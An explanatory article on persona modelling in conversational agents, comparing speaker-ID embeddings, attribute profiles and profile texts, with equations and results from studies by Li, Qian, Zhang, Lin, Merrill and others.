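# Persona modelling in conversational agents: speaker IDs, attributes and profile texts

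## Why a conversation model has no stable speaker

Persona modelling is the branch of dialogue research that tries to give a conversational agent, such as a chatbot or a game character, a consistent identity across replies. The problem took its present form in the mid-2010s, when researchers began training neural networks on millions of recorded conversations instead of writing replies by hand. The new models were fluent, but their replies were not consistent with a single speaker.

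Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) trained a model on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation and printed a set of its replies in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*. The reply to "Where do you live now?" was Los Angeles, the reply to "In which city do you live now?" was Madrid, and the reply to a question about the country was England. The model gave its age as 16, then as 18 when the question was reworded. In other replies, the speaker was born in Canada, grew up in Texas, and had studied both psychology and English literature.

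*A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) describes a similar model, trained on film subtitles rather than Twitter, that also contradicted itself. It said it was a lawyer when asked "what is your job?" and a doctor when asked "what do you do?". The same model could keep up an identity for a few lines. In one exchange it said it was a woman called Julia, born on 20 July 1977, and that it was a leader, not a follower, whichever of the two words came first in the question. Inconsistency was common but not universal, and the way these models learn explains both the consistent and the inconsistent answers.

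### From next-word prediction to many speakers

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next, given the words so far. A conversation model does the same with one more input, the message it has to answer. Jiwei Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), gives the probability of a reply $y$ to a message $x$ as a product over the words of the reply:

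$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the word in position $t$ and $n$ is the number of words. The probability of "I live in Madrid" is the probability of "I" given the question, times the probability of "live" given the question and "I", and so on to the end.

Networks compute with numbers, so the model learns an *embedding* for each word, which is a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. The embedding of "London" is closer to that of "Manchester" than to that of "pizza". An *encoder* reads the message and compresses it into another list of numbers, so that "Where do you live now?" ends up close to other questions about residence. A *decoder* starts from that list and produces the reply one word at a time, with "I", "live", "in", and then a place.

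Developers train a conversation model on millions of pairs, each containing a recorded message and the reply a person gave. For each pair, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make that reply slightly more probable. In the basic design, nothing in a pair identifies the speaker. The simplest way to generate a new reply from the trained model is greedy search, which picks the most probable word at each position and feeds it back in as input for the next. Beam search instead keeps several partial replies at once and favors the one with the highest overall probability.

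This method came from machine translation, where it works well because a French sentence has only a few good English translations, and they all mean much the same. Conversation is different, as Gao, Galley and Li (2018) explain in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, because a question like "How old are you?" has as many correct answers as there are ages, and a large collection of conversations contains most of them. Their example is a model that may answer 23, 27 or 40, each of which somebody in the training data said.

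Some invented figures show how this leads to a contradiction. Suppose the decoder has produced "I live in" and must next produce a place name, with "Los Angeles" counted as one word.

| Next word after "I live in" | Question: "Where do you live now?" | Question: "In which city do you live now?" |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| London | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Madrid | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| All other places together | 0.70 | 0.70 |

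Greedy search returns Los Angeles for the first question and Madrid for the second, although the two columns hardly differ. Slightly different people happened to answer the second wording, and when no place has more than 12 percent, a shift of three points is enough to change the top answer. Many chatbots draw the next word at random, in proportion to its probability, instead of always taking the most likely one. That would make this model's answers even less consistent. With the figures in the first column, two draws for the same question would agree on one of the three named cities only about 3 percent of the time.

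Better learning would not make the speaker consistent, because a model that matched its training data perfectly would also reproduce the disagreement among the people in it. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the incoherence to the learning algorithms but, following Li, think the data are probably the main cause. The problem disappears when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Li and colleagues remark that "I'm not pregnant" is an excellent consensus answer to "Are you pregnant?", and they regard the ordinary model as a strong competitor because it gives the consensus of some 70,000 Twitter users. It fails on questions with no majority answer, which are the ones people ask when they want to know whom they are talking to.

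Earlier answers in a conversation could supply the missing identity if the model received them as input, but often it did not. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, note that chit-chat models of the time typically received only the most recent turns, and some received a single message. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Assigning Personality/Identity to a Chatting Machine for Coherent Conversation Generation*, illustrate the result with a chatbot that answers "I am a boy" and then replies "Yes, I am a girl" to the question "Are you a girl?" Models can contradict themselves even when the earlier words are in the input. Gao and colleagues mention contradictions within a single turn, where the decoder is working from words it has just generated. People seldom ask each other the same thing twice in three turns, so the data presumably contain few examples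 from which a model could learn to stay consistent.

The same training also favours empty replies. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, listed a subtitle model's candidate answers to "How old are you?" by average log-probability, a score that lies closer to zero the likelier the reply. "I don't know" came first, at −0.79. "Twenty-five" scored −1.64, "Five" −1.66 and "Eight" −1.71. "I don't know" fits almost any question, and 0.45 percent of all the sentences in the training set contained it, which is a great deal for one phrase in so varied a collection. The characters who did state an age split their share of the probability among many different numbers. A model without a speaker therefore tends to dodge a personal question or else to answer it as a different person each time. (Researchers have since found several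 ways to push dull replies down the list, and a persona turns out to be one of them.)

### What a persona is

Li and colleagues (2016) define a persona as the character that an artificial agent plays during a conversation. It consists of background facts, a way of using language and a way of dealing with other people. They add that a persona adapts, since the same speaker shows different sides to different partners. A character in a television comedy, for example, talks one way to his sister and another way to his girlfriend. An agent with a stable persona can therefore reply differently to different people, but background facts such as its home town must stay the same.

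Personality, as psychologists use the term, is narrower than persona. It means lasting dispositions, which researchers commonly score on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A high score for extraversion may affect how an agent talks, but it does not determine where the agent was born. An agent could keep all five traits steady and still say it lives in Los Angeles in one reply and Madrid in the next. Researchers are careless about the difference. Sutcliffe (2024), in *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots*, finds authors who switch between "personality" and "persona" for the same concept, and he treats the words as interchangeable himself, as Qian and colleagues did earlier.

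A persona is different from a model of the user. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang et al., 2024) separates role-playing, in which the persona belongs to the language model, from personalization, in which it belongs to the user. An agent that leaves out steakhouses because the user is a vegetarian has a model of the user, while one that says it is a vegetarian itself has a persona. One system can have both, and some datasets describe both speakers, but success at one task is no evidence of success at the other.

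### Conditioning, and how to score it

If the training pairs leave out who is speaking, the obvious fix is to add that information. *Conditioning* means giving a model extra input so that its replies depend on it. The model then computes $p(\text{reply} \mid \text{message}, \text{persona})$ instead of $p(\text{reply} \mid \text{message})$. For example, adding "I am a vegetarian" to the input should make "steak" a less probable answer to "What did you have for dinner?". Whether it does has to be measured, and most of the older studies use some combination of three scores.

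*Perplexity* measures how little probability a model assigns to the reply a person wrote, so lower is better. A model that gives every word of that reply a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Li and colleagues lowered their Twitter model's perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2 by giving it the identity of the user who was replying.

*BLEU*, which comes from machine translation, counts the words and short word sequences that a generated reply shares with a human one. The output "I live in Leeds" shares three of its four words with the human reply "I live in London", although it names the wrong city. Good replies that use different words also get low scores. When Li and colleagues scored human replies against other people's replies to the same message, the human replies scored only about 6 percent, so a low BLEU score in this field doesn't mean that the output is gibberish.

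*Hits@1* is the share of cases in which a model ranks the true reply first among a set of candidates. It tests the model's ability to choose a reply rather than write one. Zhang and colleagues mix each true reply with 19 others from unrelated dialogues, so random guessing would score 5 percent.

All of these scores compare one reply with one moment in a recorded conversation, so they don't measure whether two replies agree with each other. The Twitter model could improve on every score and still give its age as 16 in one reply and 18 in another. An improvement in perplexity is good evidence that the extra input carries information about the speaker, but showing that an agent has become consistent requires a test, human or automated, that compares its answers with each other.

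### Three ways to supply the missing speaker

The models behind today's assistants are much larger than those of 2016, but their training begins in the same way, with predicting the next word in text by a great many people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a model that can simulate many characters, one of which, the Assistant, developers bring out and refine by further training. An assistant therefore has a default character, though *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) finds the model only loosely tied to it. A developer who wants a different character writes a description at the start of the conversation, with no new training. This is also conditioning, and Tseng and colleagues call it the predominant approach to role-playing. Earlier researchers had to work out what such an input should contain, and they never quite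 agreed.

*Recent Trends in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Chen, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) reviews 22 datasets and sorts their ways of representing a persona into speaker labels, attributes and descriptive sentences. Li and colleagues (2016) used speaker labels. Each utterance in their training data carries a speaker ID, and the model learns a list of numbers for each ID from that person's conversations. Much of the method's appeal was that nobody had to describe the speakers, since labelling the age, country and dialect of tens of thousands of users by hand would have been very expensive. The method can also pick up a manner of speaking that few people could put into words.

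Qian and colleagues objected that a new chatbot has no conversations before its release from which to learn an identity. They also wanted the chatbot's identity to match the one its company had announced, as well as stay consistent. A chatbot that always claims to be a 40-year-old from Texas is consistent, but it fails this requirement if the company has announced a small boy. Their solution is an attribute profile, which is a list of keys and values. Their sample agent is Wang Zai, a 3-year-old boy who likes cartoons and plays the piano.

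Zhang and colleagues also wanted an explicit identity, in contrast to the "hard-to-interpret latent variables" of the learned approach, but they wrote it as a profile text, a few short sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" and "My father used to work for Ford". A fixed list of keys is unlikely to have a slot for a father's former employer. But sentences make the model's task harder, because it has to work out which of them bears on the question, whereas in a system with six known keys, a separate component can be trained to pick the right one. Sentences have still been more popular than attributes, and 15 of the 22 datasets that Chen and colleagues list use them, one alongside attributes.

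The practical dispute stems from a disagreement about how much of a speaker a description can capture. If an identity consists mostly of facts, such as a home town and an age, somebody can write it down in advance and compare the agent's replies with it. But if it also includes the way a particular person from Manchester talks about dinner, the best record is that person's own conversation, from which a model learns a list of numbers that nobody can easily read or correct.

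## Learning an identity from a speaker's own conversations

Ordinary conversation reveals a lot about the speaker. Someone who says they had "spag bol" (spaghetti bolognese) for dinner is very likely British, and someone who ends every sentence with an exclamation mark is showing a style that no form would ask about. A person writing a description has to decide beforehand which facts matter, whereas a record of the speaker's conversations already contains their dialect, work, opinions and habits.

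Often no description of the speaker exists. Al-Rfou, Pickett and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Contextual Cues*, worked with comments from the forum site Reddit, whose users write under pseudonyms, so they could not build profiles from age or income as earlier researchers had. A written description may also lack detail. Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning*, argue that a few sentences rarely capture a persona and that the person's own dialogues are a better source.

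Li and colleagues show what a model can pick up this way. They chose ten Twitter users at random and had their model answer three questions as each of them. Asked about a home town, the model answered Manchester for one user, Liverpool for another and Texas for a third. Asked about dinner, it gave the Manchester user chicken and chips and the Texan Mexican food, and three of the ten had spag bol. Nobody had told it where any of these people lived. (Not every answer was a success. One user's reply to "Where is your hometown?" was "My hometown.")

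### The Speaker Model

These answers come from the Speaker Model, which gives each speaker ID in the training data its own vector (a list of numbers). The decoder receives this vector each time it produces a word.

The decoder is a type of network called an LSTM, which carries a state from one word to the next. An ordinary LSTM decoder computes its new state from two things, the previous state $h_{t-1}$ and the embedding $e_t$ of the current word. The Speaker Model adds a third, the vector $v_s$ of the speaker $s$:

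$$[z_1;\, z_2;\, z_3;\, z_4] = W\,[h_{t-1};\, e_t;\, v_s]$$

$$i_t = \sigma(z_1), \quad f_t = \sigma(z_2), \quad o_t = \sigma(z_3), \quad l_t = \tanh(z_4)$$

$$c_t = f_t \cdot c_{t-1} + i_t \cdot l_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \cdot \tanh(c_t)$$

The model stacks the three lists, multiplies them by a table of learned weights $W$, splits the result into four parts and squashes each part into a fixed range. One part is the new content $l_t$, and the other three are gates with values between 0 and 1. The gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content enters the memory $c_t$, $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays, and $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes into the new state $h_t$. The model computes the probabilities of the next word from $h_t$.

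The multiplication by $W$ splits into three parts that add up, one for each list:

$$W\,[h_{t-1};\, e_t;\, v_s] = W_h h_{t-1} + W_e e_t + W_v v_s$$

The last part, the speaker's vector, is the same at every word of every reply by that speaker, but its effect on the decoder depends on the words so far. It can make "England" more probable after "I live in" and "chips" more probable after "I had". If the decoder received the vector only once, at the start of the reply, it would have to keep the information in memory until a word depended on it.

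The numbers in $v_s$ start out random, like the rest of the model's parameters, and training adjusts them to reduce prediction errors. Suppose a user called Rob once wrote "I live in England" and the model gave "England" a low probability in that position. The training algorithm slightly adjusts every number that contributed to the error, including those in Rob's vector. Because only Rob's replies change his vector, while everyone's replies change the weights in $W$, after enough of his replies the vector holds information that helps predict what Rob in particular will write.

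Two people who use the same words end up with vectors that are close together, because those vectors need to shift the model's word predictions in similar ways. The model can then apply one speaker's answer to the other. Li and colleagues describe two speakers who both sound distinctly British. In the training data, somebody asks the first where he lives, and he says the UK, but nobody asks the second. Because their vectors are close, the model also becomes more likely to answer "the UK" for the second speaker. This is a guess based on speaking style, and it would be wrong for a Londoner who has moved to Toronto.

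To train the model, Li and colleagues took six months of Twitter conversation from 2012 and kept users who had taken part in at least 60 exchanges. That left 74,003 users and about 24.7 million exchanges, each consisting of a message, the turn before it and the reply. Training ran for about a month on one graphics processor. The resulting fall in perplexity, from 47.2 to 42.2, means that a typical word of the real reply received about 12 percent more probability. (BLEU rose too, by less when the system already re-ranked its candidates to avoid dull replies.)

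### Adding the person addressed

The Speaker-Addressee Model of Li and colleagues lets a reply depend on the listener as well. It combines two vectors, $v_s$ for the speaker and $v_a$ for the addressee:

$$V_{s,a} = \tanh(W_1 v_s + W_2 v_a)$$

The combined vector $V_{s,a}$ replaces $v_s$ in the decoder. Because $W_1$ and $W_2$ contain different weights, a brother speaking to his sister gets a different vector from the sister speaking to him. If two people never talked to each other in the training data, the model can still draw on a conversation between two others who resemble them.

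The Twitter data recorded who wrote each reply but not whom it addressed, so Li and colleagues used scripts from two television comedies, *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, with 13 main characters and 69,565 turns. Because that was too little text to learn English from, they first trained an ordinary model on more than 60 million lines of film subtitles, then adapted it to the scripts.

Perplexity fell from 27.3 for the ordinary model to 25.4 with the speaker's vector and 25.0 with vectors for both speaker and addressee. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between the two persona models, which they attributed to the size of the dataset. In the printed examples, the replies reflect the addressee. When Monica asks "Do you love me?", the model replies as Chandler that he wants to marry her. When Ross asks Rachel, her reply ends with the stage direction "(kisses him)". The speaker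 has less effect in these examples, and Sheldon and Penny answer Emily with the same sentence.

Later work suggests that the addressee matters more than that small gain implies. In *When Harry Meets Superman*, Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim (2025) gave a language model the biographies of two film characters and had it write their dialogue. A second model then had to pick one speaker's biography out of three similar ones, where guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time. It was right 70.3 percent of the time when the two characters belonged together, like Harry and Sally, and 49.6 percent when they did not, like Harry and Superman. The topic made almost no difference (56.6 percent for familiar topics, 56.1 for unfamiliar ones). Human judges did worse overall, but they were also more accurate with familiar partners (49.7 percent) than unfamiliar ones (37.3). The characters came from written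 biographies rather than learned vectors, so the experiment doesn't test the Speaker-Addressee Model itself, but it does suggest that a model can lose much of a persona when the partner changes.

### Whether the answers agree

Li and colleagues asked crowdsourced judges whether two answers fitted together, because the judges didn't know the real users and couldn't tell whether a reply sounded like them. They wrote 24 pairs of questions that a single person should answer consistently, such as "What country do you live in?" and "What city do you live in?", or "Are you vegan or vegetarian?" and "Do you eat beef?". For the first pair, "England" and "London" count as consistent and "UK" and "Chicago" as inconsistent.

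For each pair of questions, the researchers collected the Speaker Model's answers for 20 randomly chosen users, for a total of 480 pairs of answers. Five judges compared each pair with the ordinary model's answers, shown in random order, and said which system was clearly or somewhat more consistent. Excluding ties, they preferred the Speaker Model in 56.7 percent of cases. They clearly preferred the Speaker Model in 6.1 percent of cases and the ordinary model in 1.6 percent.

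The vectors help only a little, and Li and colleagues themselves call the gains "not spectacular". Chance would give 50 percent, and judges seldom saw a clear difference in either direction. The clear preferences are better evidence, favouring the vectors by nearly four to one, but they make up a small share of the cases.

The complete table in *Teaching Machines to Converse* shows the method working for one sample user and failing for another. The first user is from England, lives in London, studied business and is 18, however the question is worded. The second lives in Jakarta and correctly answers "Indonesia" when asked for a country, but answers "England" to "Where are you from?" This user also majors in business but studied psychology in college, and answers 18 to "How old are you?" but 16 to "What is your age?"

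The equation helps explain such failures, because the vector shifts the probabilities of words and doesn't store an age. If the second user's tweets contain little about age, the vector only weakly favours any one number, and the wording of the question can still determine whether the model answers 16 or 18, as it did with no speaker. The model can match a city to its country more easily because thousands of other people mention Jakarta and Indonesia together. Li and colleagues describe the model as a trade-off between a model of one person and a general model of conversation, and when there isn't enough evidence about the person, the answer comes from the general model.

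### How much talk it takes

The quality of a speaker's vector is limited by the conversations it is learned from. In *Multi-Task Learning for Speaker-Role Adaptation in Neural Conversation Models*, Luan, Brockett and colleagues (2017) object that the Speaker Model depends on large amounts of conversational data that closely match the intended persona. Such data may be scarce or unavailable for a doctor, a nurse or a travel agent.

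The Reddit experiment shows how well learned vectors can work and how much data they take. Al-Rfou and colleagues learned a vector of 300 numbers for each of 400,000 users, the least active of whom had written 922 comments. Rather than writing replies, their system picked the true reply from a set that also held 99 random comments. Given only the message, it was right 49.2 percent of the time. Adding up to 25 earlier messages from the same conversation raised this to 55.5 percent. Adding the vector of the person replying instead helped more, raising it to 60.5 percent. With both, the system reached 63.5 percent.

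Part of that gain may reflect what people like to talk about rather than their character. Random comments come from all over a site with more than 300,000 sub-forums, so a vector that recorded only a person's favourite topics would rule out many of them. The vectors were also slow to train, and began to influence the predictions only after more than 100 million examples. They helped much less when the network could rely on the message instead, so Al-Rfou and colleagues made a separate part of the network predict the reply from the author alone. This raised the gain from the vector from 5 points to 11. For a user who was not in the training data, they propose, but did not test, starting from a random vector and refining it during the conversation while the rest of the model stays fixed.

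Luan and colleagues make up for the shortage of conversation by using a person's single posts. Most people on Twitter write far more of these than replies, and a post also shows how its author writes. Their method trains two networks that share one decoder. The first learns to answer messages by training on the conversations of about 7,000 users. The second, an autoencoder, reads a post by the target person and learns to reproduce it. Training alternates between the two tasks, so the shared decoder learns both how to hold a conversation and how the target person writes. The target person's vector starts out random and is learned from the posts alone.

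They tested this on 20 people, keeping all of those people's conversations for development and testing. Perplexity on the test conversations fell from 61.17 to 43.21. Human judges read five tweets by the target person and chose which system's reply the same person was more likely to have written. The new model beat the baseline by 0.514 to 0.486, a small but statistically significant margin. Gains varied widely between people. They were large for a technical support worker and for a user who was fond of exclamation marks, but small for people who mostly chatted about daily life. When a customer complains of being sent back to the login page, the baseline thanks them for the information, while the adapted model suggests clearing the cache and cookies. This reply reflects the support worker's role more than the individual, which may be enough for a company. Each of the 20 people had supplied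 at least 9,000 posts, so although the method requires a different kind of data, it still requires a lot of it.

Lin and colleagues cut the quantity itself. Their technique, meta-learning, looks for a starting point from which a model can learn any new speaker quickly. Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's parameters and $L_p$ for its prediction error on dialogues by persona $p$. Training first takes a small step towards that persona, using some of its dialogues:

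$$\theta'_p = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_p^{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the step, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. The algorithm then checks the adjusted model on other dialogues by the same persona and changes the starting point $\theta$ to make that second error smaller, summed over many personas:

$$\min_\theta \sum_p L_p^{\text{valid}}(\theta'_p)$$

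This procedure trains a model to predict each person well after a short round of further training on a few of their dialogues, whereas ordinary training aims for a model that predicts everyone reasonably well without that step. The model can therefore adapt to a new speaker without a vector or a description.

Lin and colleagues ran their test on Persona-Chat, a collection of dialogues that Zhang and colleagues built by asking crowdworkers to play characters described in short profile texts. Each profile has 8.3 dialogues on average. Lin and colleagues held out one dialogue at a time, trained on the others, and asked people to score replies as consistent with the profile (1), neutral (0) or contradictory (−1).

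| Source of the reply | Perplexity (lower is better) | Consistency, as rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the profile text | 30.42 | 0.011 |
| Ordinary model, then trained on the persona's dialogues | 32.96 | 0.038 |
| Meta-learned model, then trained on the persona's dialogues | 41.64 | 0.197 |
| Human replies | – | 0.234 |

The meta-learned model scored close to the human replies on consistency without being given the profile, while the model that was given it scored barely above neutral. On an automatic measure of consistency, the meta-learned model needed only three dialogues to beat the model with the profile. Its perplexity, however, was the worst of the three models. Lin and colleagues conclude that perplexity doesn't track human judgment here.

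Persona-Chat's crowdworkers had a list of facts to bring up in a few turns, so their dialogues are probably much denser in personal facts than ordinary talk. Lin and colleagues also grouped the dialogues by profile, so one "speaker" may be several workers playing the same part. Their experiment shows that a few dialogues can convey the contents of a short profile, but it gives no evidence that they can convey how a particular person talks, which the learned approach was supposed to do well. In *Generating Personalized Dialogue via Multi-Task Meta-Learning*, Lee, Lee and Gan (2021) combined profile texts with conversations. Their model is trained to reconstruct the profile text but uses only the conversation when it replies, and they report that this makes its replies more consistent.

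None of these methods makes a learned identity easier to read or correct. An engineer who wants the user in Jakarta to stay 18 has no age entry to change, only a list of numbers that jointly affect the user's age, dialect and answers about dinner. The engineer could invent conversations in which this user is always 18 and train the model on them, but that is an indirect way of writing a description.

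### Real speakers in large language models

Researchers can now start from a large language model that already writes fluently and train it a little further on the speech of particular people, a step known as fine-tuning. Vectors for individuals also survive. *IntPro* (2026) mentions systems that compress a person's past interactions into an embedding and feed it to a language model. In that work the vector stands for the user, so that the system can serve them better, and not for a character that the system plays. (Interpretability researchers also speak of "persona vectors", but they mean directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits, which no single person's conversations define.)

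*Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025) is the most direct recent test of what real speech adds to a description. The study used Zoom recordings of public meetings of an appeals court in Washington DC, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. Zoom highlights the named tile of whoever is talking, so software could label every turn with its speaker. The researchers fine-tuned three language models on the resulting 1.72 million words of transcript and had the models simulate whole meetings, with each participant speaking in turn.

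The comparison is fair to descriptions because the models without fine-tuning received a detailed prompt, with a summary of the speaker's goals, tone and policy views, examples of the speaker's statements, and figures such as how often the speaker asks questions. The fine-tuned models received the same prompt. Merrill and Srivastava then trained classifiers on the real transcripts and used them to score the simulated turns. A turn is *plausible* if a classifier for the intended speaker labels it as that person's, and *distinctive* if another classifier, choosing among all the speakers in that setting, identifies the right one.

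| Model | Plausible: prompt only | Plausible: fine-tuned | Right speaker: prompt only | Right speaker: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

Each setting has between six and eight main speakers, so guessing would be right about one time in seven, or 0.14. With a prompt alone, the simulated members of a school board could be told apart hardly better than by chance. Fine-tuning improved all three models, but they still missed the intended speaker more than two thirds of the time. The averages cover only three settings, and the results vary a good deal between them, so the gain for any single model is uncertain. Tagging turns in the transcripts by what they do, such as proposing a motion, raised the best score only to 0.33.

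The classifier accounts for some of the shortfall. On real speech, it recognised a few participants about 80 percent of the time and others less than a third of the time, and Merrill and Srivastava left the least recognisable speakers out of the main figures. The amount of speech per person also varied widely, with one school board member contributing fewer than 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and one councillor nearly 198,000.

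Even so, imitating a meeting is clearly much easier than imitating one person in it. Fine-tuning cut perplexity by roughly half, and crowdworkers shown a real and a simulated excerpt side by side identified the real one less than half the time. The model could achieve both results without telling one board member from another.

The written description still helped after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models reproduced their speakers much worse when the researchers removed the whole prompt, but better when they removed only the behavioural figures or the sample utterances. The models seem to learn most of a speaker's manner from training, while the prompt identifies the speaker and the topic of the meeting.

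Occhipinti and colleagues found a related difference in their film characters. A model that had only the characters' biographies tended to copy from them. Rare words from the biographies appeared in its dialogues at a rate of 41 percent, compared with 5 percent after fine-tuning on film dialogue and 6 percent in the original scripts. The copying made the characters easier to identify, since a judge with the biographies could match the words, but it also made them state biographical details more often than people usually do in conversation.

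Fine-tuning therefore partly fulfils the old promise of capturing how a person talks, at least for people with hours of recorded speech. A newly invented character has no past conversations to learn from, so its makers still have to write down who it is.

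## Stating an identity as attributes

The makers of a new chatbot usually choose a few facts about it in advance, such as its name, its age and the city it comes from. Qian and colleagues built their system around an attribute profile of such facts, partly because people ask chatbots for a lot of personal information, particularly at the start of a conversation.

The profile works like a form, which makes the agent easy to check and edit. If the profile contains age = 3, a tester can ask the agent its age and mark the reply right or wrong. An engineer who wants the agent to be four can change that single entry.

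### From "age = 3" to a sentence

When a user asks this agent "How old are you?", a component called the profile detector computes the probability that the reply should use the profile. The probability should be close to 1 for this question, but close to 0 for "How old is your sister?" and "Guess how old I am", because the profile holds only the agent's own age. A detector that reacted to the words "how old" would make the agent give its own age as its sister's. To train the detector, Qian and colleagues used about 200 text patterns to pull 76,930 exchanges from the Chinese social network Weibo. Thirteen annotators then marked whether each message really asked for one of six facts: name, gender, age, city, weight or star sign.

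If $z = 1$ means that the reply should use the profile, the probability of a reply $y$ to a message $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x, \text{profile}) = P(z{=}0 \mid x)\,P^{\text{fr}}(y \mid x) + P(z{=}1 \mid x)\,P^{\text{bi}}(y \mid x, v)$$

Here $P^{\text{fr}}$ is an ordinary decoder, which has no access to the profile, and $P^{\text{bi}}$ is a decoder whose output must include the profile value $v$. In practice the system uses one decoder or the other. "How old is your sister?" should go to the ordinary decoder, which can generate any age for the sister.

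For the agent's own age, the detector next has to choose an entry. It joins the numbers that represent the question, $q$, to the embeddings of each key $k_i$ and its value $v_i$, and turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$\beta_i = \text{softmax}_i\big(W\,[q;\, k_i;\, v_i]\big)$$

The entry with the highest $\beta_i$ wins, which here should be age, with the value 3.

An ordinary decoder would start with the first word of the reply and might never arrive at the 3. The bidirectional decoder starts from the 3 and works outwards. One half produces the words before it in reverse order, "am" and then "I". The other half reads "I am 3" and continues with "years old". With $y^b$ for the words before the value and $y^f$ for the words after it, the probability of the whole sentence is

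$$P^{\text{bi}}(y \mid x, v) = P^b(y^b \mid x, v)\; P^f(y^f \mid y^b, x, v)$$

The design guarantees that the right value appears in the reply, but it makes training awkward, because hardly anybody who writes on Weibo is three years old. The decoder has to learn to build sentences around a value that its training replies don't contain. Qian and colleagues solve this with a position detector, which looks for the word in a real reply that the profile value could replace. Their example is a person who answers a question about special skills with "I am good at playing violin", while the agent's profile has the piano. The detector picks the word $y_j$ whose embedding is most similar to that of the value, using cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

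$$P(j \mid y, v) \propto \cos(y_j, v)$$

"Violin" is the word in the sentence closest to "piano", so training uses it as the starting word and teaches the decoder to build the rest of the sentence around it. In the same way, a reply from a 25-year-old can teach the decoder how people state an age. When the agent talks to users, the position detector is off and the decoder starts from the agent's real profile value.

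### How well it worked

Four people wrote 600 test messages. Half asked for one of the six facts, and the other half should not have triggered the profile, like the question about the sister. The researchers also assembled 240 short sessions, each with three questions about the same fact. They counted a session as consistent only if no reply conflicted with the profile, and as varied if all three replies used different wording.

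| System | Correct replies | Consistent sessions | Varied sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 22.3% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Detector, then the bare value as the reply | 40.2% | 58.3% | 2.1% |
| Detector, then decoding forwards from the value | 40.3% | 47.5% | 10.0% |
| Full system, trained with random starting words | 41.8% | 46.7% | 21.2% |
| Full system | 44.2% | 60.8% | 33.3% |

The session scores are strict, because a session fails if any of its three replies is bad. If the replies in a session were independent, a session score of 60.8 percent would correspond to about 85 percent of single replies agreeing with the profile, and the ordinary model's 2.1 percent to about 28 percent. The share of correct replies is lower, perhaps because the profile contains no answer to half of the 600 messages.

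The system in the second row, which answers "How old are you?" with "Three" and nothing else, was consistent in about 140 of the 240 sessions, compared with about 146 for the full system. Nearly all of the gain in consistency therefore comes from looking up the value. The bidirectional decoder mainly lets the agent phrase the same answer in several ways, which matters in conversation because repeating a one-word answer sounds mechanical.

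Because the system relies mainly on the lookup, the detector's errors limit the whole system. On the hand-written messages, the detector was right about whether to use the profile 82.0 percent of the time, and it chose the right key 70.5 percent of the time. Both figures were a few points higher on Weibo messages like those in its training data. When the detector misses a question about age, the ordinary decoder answers with whatever age is probable. The answer can still be right. In one printed session, a user asks the three-year-old agent whether it is 15, and it replies that it isn't yet. That reply doesn't contain the profile value, so it presumably came from the ordinary decoder and was right by luck.

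The position detector was at least 85 percent accurate for every key except the name, for which it was 35 percent accurate because the names in the profiles rarely occur in the training data. To add four new keys (hobby, idol, speciality and employer), Qian and colleagues had to write another 79 text patterns and retrain the model, which then replied correctly to 39.6 percent of messages about those keys.

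Stating an identity as attributes doesn't enable the system to infer one fact from another. If a user asks a five-year-old boy agent "Are you married?", a person who knows that five-year-olds don't marry could answer from the age in the profile. The system can't, because it has no key for marriage. A developer could add one, but would then need more keys for similar questions, such as whether the boy has a driving licence.

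### Several traits at once

People rarely state their attributes outright. A woman may call herself a tomboy without using the word "female", and an older writer may show her age by writing formally. In *Personalized Dialogue Generation with Diversified Traits*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2019) object that the earlier system forces the profile value into the reply and depends on hand-labelled examples. They wanted a model to learn how each attribute affects what people say by training on a very large collection of ordinary conversations.

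The PersonalDialog dataset contains 20.83 million Weibo dialogues by 8.47 million speakers. It records up to five traits that users had published about themselves: gender, age, location, interest tags and a short self-description. The model uses the first three. All speakers with the same trait value share an embedding for it, so if a woman from Guangdong has written only two comments, the model can still draw on what it learned from the comments of all other women and of everyone else from Guangdong.

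The model fuses the trait embeddings $v_{t_1}, \dots, v_{t_N}$ into a single persona vector. Zheng and colleagues tried averaging them and laying them end to end, but a weighted sum generally worked best:

$$v_p = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, v_{t_i}$$

The weights $w_i$ sum to 1, and the model recomputes them for each word from the decoder's current state. In one published example, a reply to a post about Yunnan province, gender has the largest weight in the eager opening, "come on, come on", and location has the largest weight in "I am still waiting for you".

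The persona vector can then enter the decoder at the point where it chooses a word. If $h_t$ is the decoder's state, the probabilities over the vocabulary are

$$p_t = \text{softmax}\big(a_t W_1 h_t + (1-a_t)\,W_2 v_p + b\big)$$

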